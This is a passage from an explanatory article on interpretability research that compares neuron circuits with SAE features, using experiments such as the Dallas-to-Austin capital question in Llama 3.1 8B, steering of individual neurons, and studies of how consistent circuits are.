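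The neurons in a small circuit can still be polysemantic. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". The test sentences are all in English, so only the first role matters for them. The experiment shows that few neurons matter for this behaviour, but the model as a whole could still have extensive superposition.

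### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to connect Dallas to Texas and then Texas to its capital. Lindsey and colleagues had traced the same reasoning in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what MLP layers compute.

This time the researchers ranked neurons by their contribution to the model's five highest logits and kept those that supplied at least 0.5% of the total. That left 257 neurons. Using automatically generated descriptions, they picked out 23 that seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found:

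| Group | Neurons | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | All include the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

They then steered each group, multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "State". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, led the model to name the capitals of other states.

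The strongest result concerns neuron 8079 in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group. The researchers scaled its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions that ask for a state capital. Scaling this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". "Texas" doesn't appear in the question, so the model must have computed the state even when it didn't output the capital. This is good evidence that identifying the state and producing its capital are separate steps.

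The effect is also much larger than the one Gurnee and colleagues found when they removed single neurons from Pythia 6.9B. But Gurnee and colleagues used probes to select neurons that carry information, while Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and looked at one narrow kind of question.

The evidence for the six groups is weaker. The researchers chose the 23 neurons, 9% of the 257, by hand, knowing which groups the earlier study had found. Neither of the two "Dallas" neurons has a description specific to Dallas. Each group also had many chances to change the answer, because the steering factor was chosen from a range. Steering random groups of equally influential neurons over the same range would show how much of the effect depends on choosing the right ones.

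The researchers had also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons are always active, so studying them reveals little about capitals in particular, but the model may still need them to answer. The result therefore outlines what is distinctive about the task but does not fully explain how the model performs it.

Another of their experiments relies less on descriptions. For 10,000 addition problems, they searched for neurons whose contribution to the output separated answers ending in a given digit from the rest. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron with an AUC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 (an AUC of 0.1 is as informative as one of 0.9). But a neuron's contribution depends on the answer tokens as well as on its activation. A neuron that was always equally active and always promoted numbers ending in 7 could also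 score well, so the result doesn't by itself show that the neurons' activations track the last digit.

### How researchers describe neurons automatically

The neuron descriptions came from earlier work by Choi and colleagues. A language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron from text that activated it. A second model, the simulator, used each candidate to predict the neuron's activation on every token, and the researchers kept the candidate that gave the most accurate predictions. Gated neurons can have positive or negative activations, so each neuron has a separate description for each sign.

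The usual score for a neuron description is the correlation between the neuron's true activations and those a simulator predicts from the description, so it depends partly on the simulator's skill. Feldhus and Kopf also note that different prompts can produce different descriptions of the same neuron, and that language models often write descriptions that are too broad. Other scoring methods have the simulator give a yes-or-no answer about a whole text, or check whether steering the neuron has the effect its description implies.

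Automatic descriptions are a weak basis for choosing neurons for a circuit. Arora and colleagues inspected neuron 4140 in layer 17 by hand and found that its positive activations mark plural nouns in several languages. The automatic description of those activations begins "words indicating qualities or categories", while the description of its negative activations mentions a plural suffix. Someone searching the descriptions for neurons that respond to plurals could miss this neuron or get its sign wrong.

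The descriptions also cover only what activates a neuron, not what it writes to the residual stream. For example, the description of neuron 8079 mentions the word "is" in text about state capitals, but only steering showed that the neuron helps the model produce the name of a capital.

### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

The sentences used to find the agreement circuits all follow a few templates, so it isn't surprising that the same neurons mattered for most of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether this holds for other tasks. It used five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic problems and school science questions.

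For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of all neurons that made this list in at least half of the examples. They then measured two properties:

- **Consistency:** the average share of an example's neurons that belong to the task's circuit.
- **Specificity:** the loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average loss from ablating the circuits of the other tasks.

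They did the same with whole attention heads and MLP layers as the units. The table gives results for integrated gradients and for RelP:

| Unit | Median consistency | Specificity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 |
| Neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Circuits of neurons are therefore fairly specific to their task but differ greatly from one example to the next. Still, 4% is more than chance would produce, because almost no neuron would make the list in half of 1,000 examples if each example's 10% were chosen at random.

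These results limit what we can learn about a task in general from a circuit of neurons, but they don't contradict the agreement experiment. The top 10% is at least 22,900 neurons in these models, and most of them probably contribute very little. Consistency was also low for smaller circuits, but the smallest that Li and Subramani tried still had more than 2,000 neurons per example. The 200 most important neurons might recur much more often.

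More seriously, the circuit depends on the method used to rank neurons. For the same task, the circuits from integrated gradients and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.16, where 1 means identical circuits and 0 means no neurons in common. The list of neurons "responsible" for a behaviour therefore depends partly on the attribution method, even if ablating the neurons on either list damages the behaviour.

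#### The same test on SAE features

Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. Average consistency was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and most of the difference came from one task, addition. Replacing neurons with SAE features therefore didn't solve the consistency problem. Specificity was almost the same, at 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons.

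The feature circuits were much smaller, however, with 226 features on average compared with 2,242 neurons, and ablating them did about as much damage. Part of this gap comes from how the study set the limits, so it is weaker evidence for SAEs, and against the finding that the two kinds of circuit are equally small, than it seems. For neurons, the study took 10% of all 239,616, or about 24,000 per example. For SAEs, it took 10% of the features whose activations differed between the two versions of an example, or roughly 1,100 to 3,100. A fair comparison would use circuits with the same number of units and measure which ablation did more damage.

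The SAEs also failed to explain much of the variance in the residual stream, including 53% of it in layer 22. When the researchers ablated features, they kept this unexplained part in place, so the model could still use whatever information it contained.

### Whether there is a right unit

An ideal set of units would be complete, and none of its units would divide into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs meet this ideal by comparing SAEs of different sizes, including eight with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

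They added features one at a time from a 1,536-feature SAE to the 768-feature SAE. If a feature's direction was unlike any in the smaller SAE, adding it tended to make the reconstruction more accurate, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. If the smaller SAE already had a similar feature, adding the new one tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE then counted the same information twice.

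Larger SAEs are more complete, but their features are often combinations of simpler ones. A second SAE trained on the feature directions of the first split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The penalty on active features encourages such combinations. An SAE with three features for colours and three for shapes needs two active features to describe a blue square, while an SAE with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The nine-feature SAE therefore gets a lower penalty, even though its features are less basic.

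Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs may still be useful, and suggest trying several sizes to see which suits the task. A list of SAE features therefore depends on the researcher's choices, whereas the model fixes the list of neurons. This makes neurons easier to compare across studies, but no less polysemantic. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should explain as much as they can with neurons before training something else, and that new SAE methods should include MLP neurons as a baseline, though they don't claim that neurons are the right unit.
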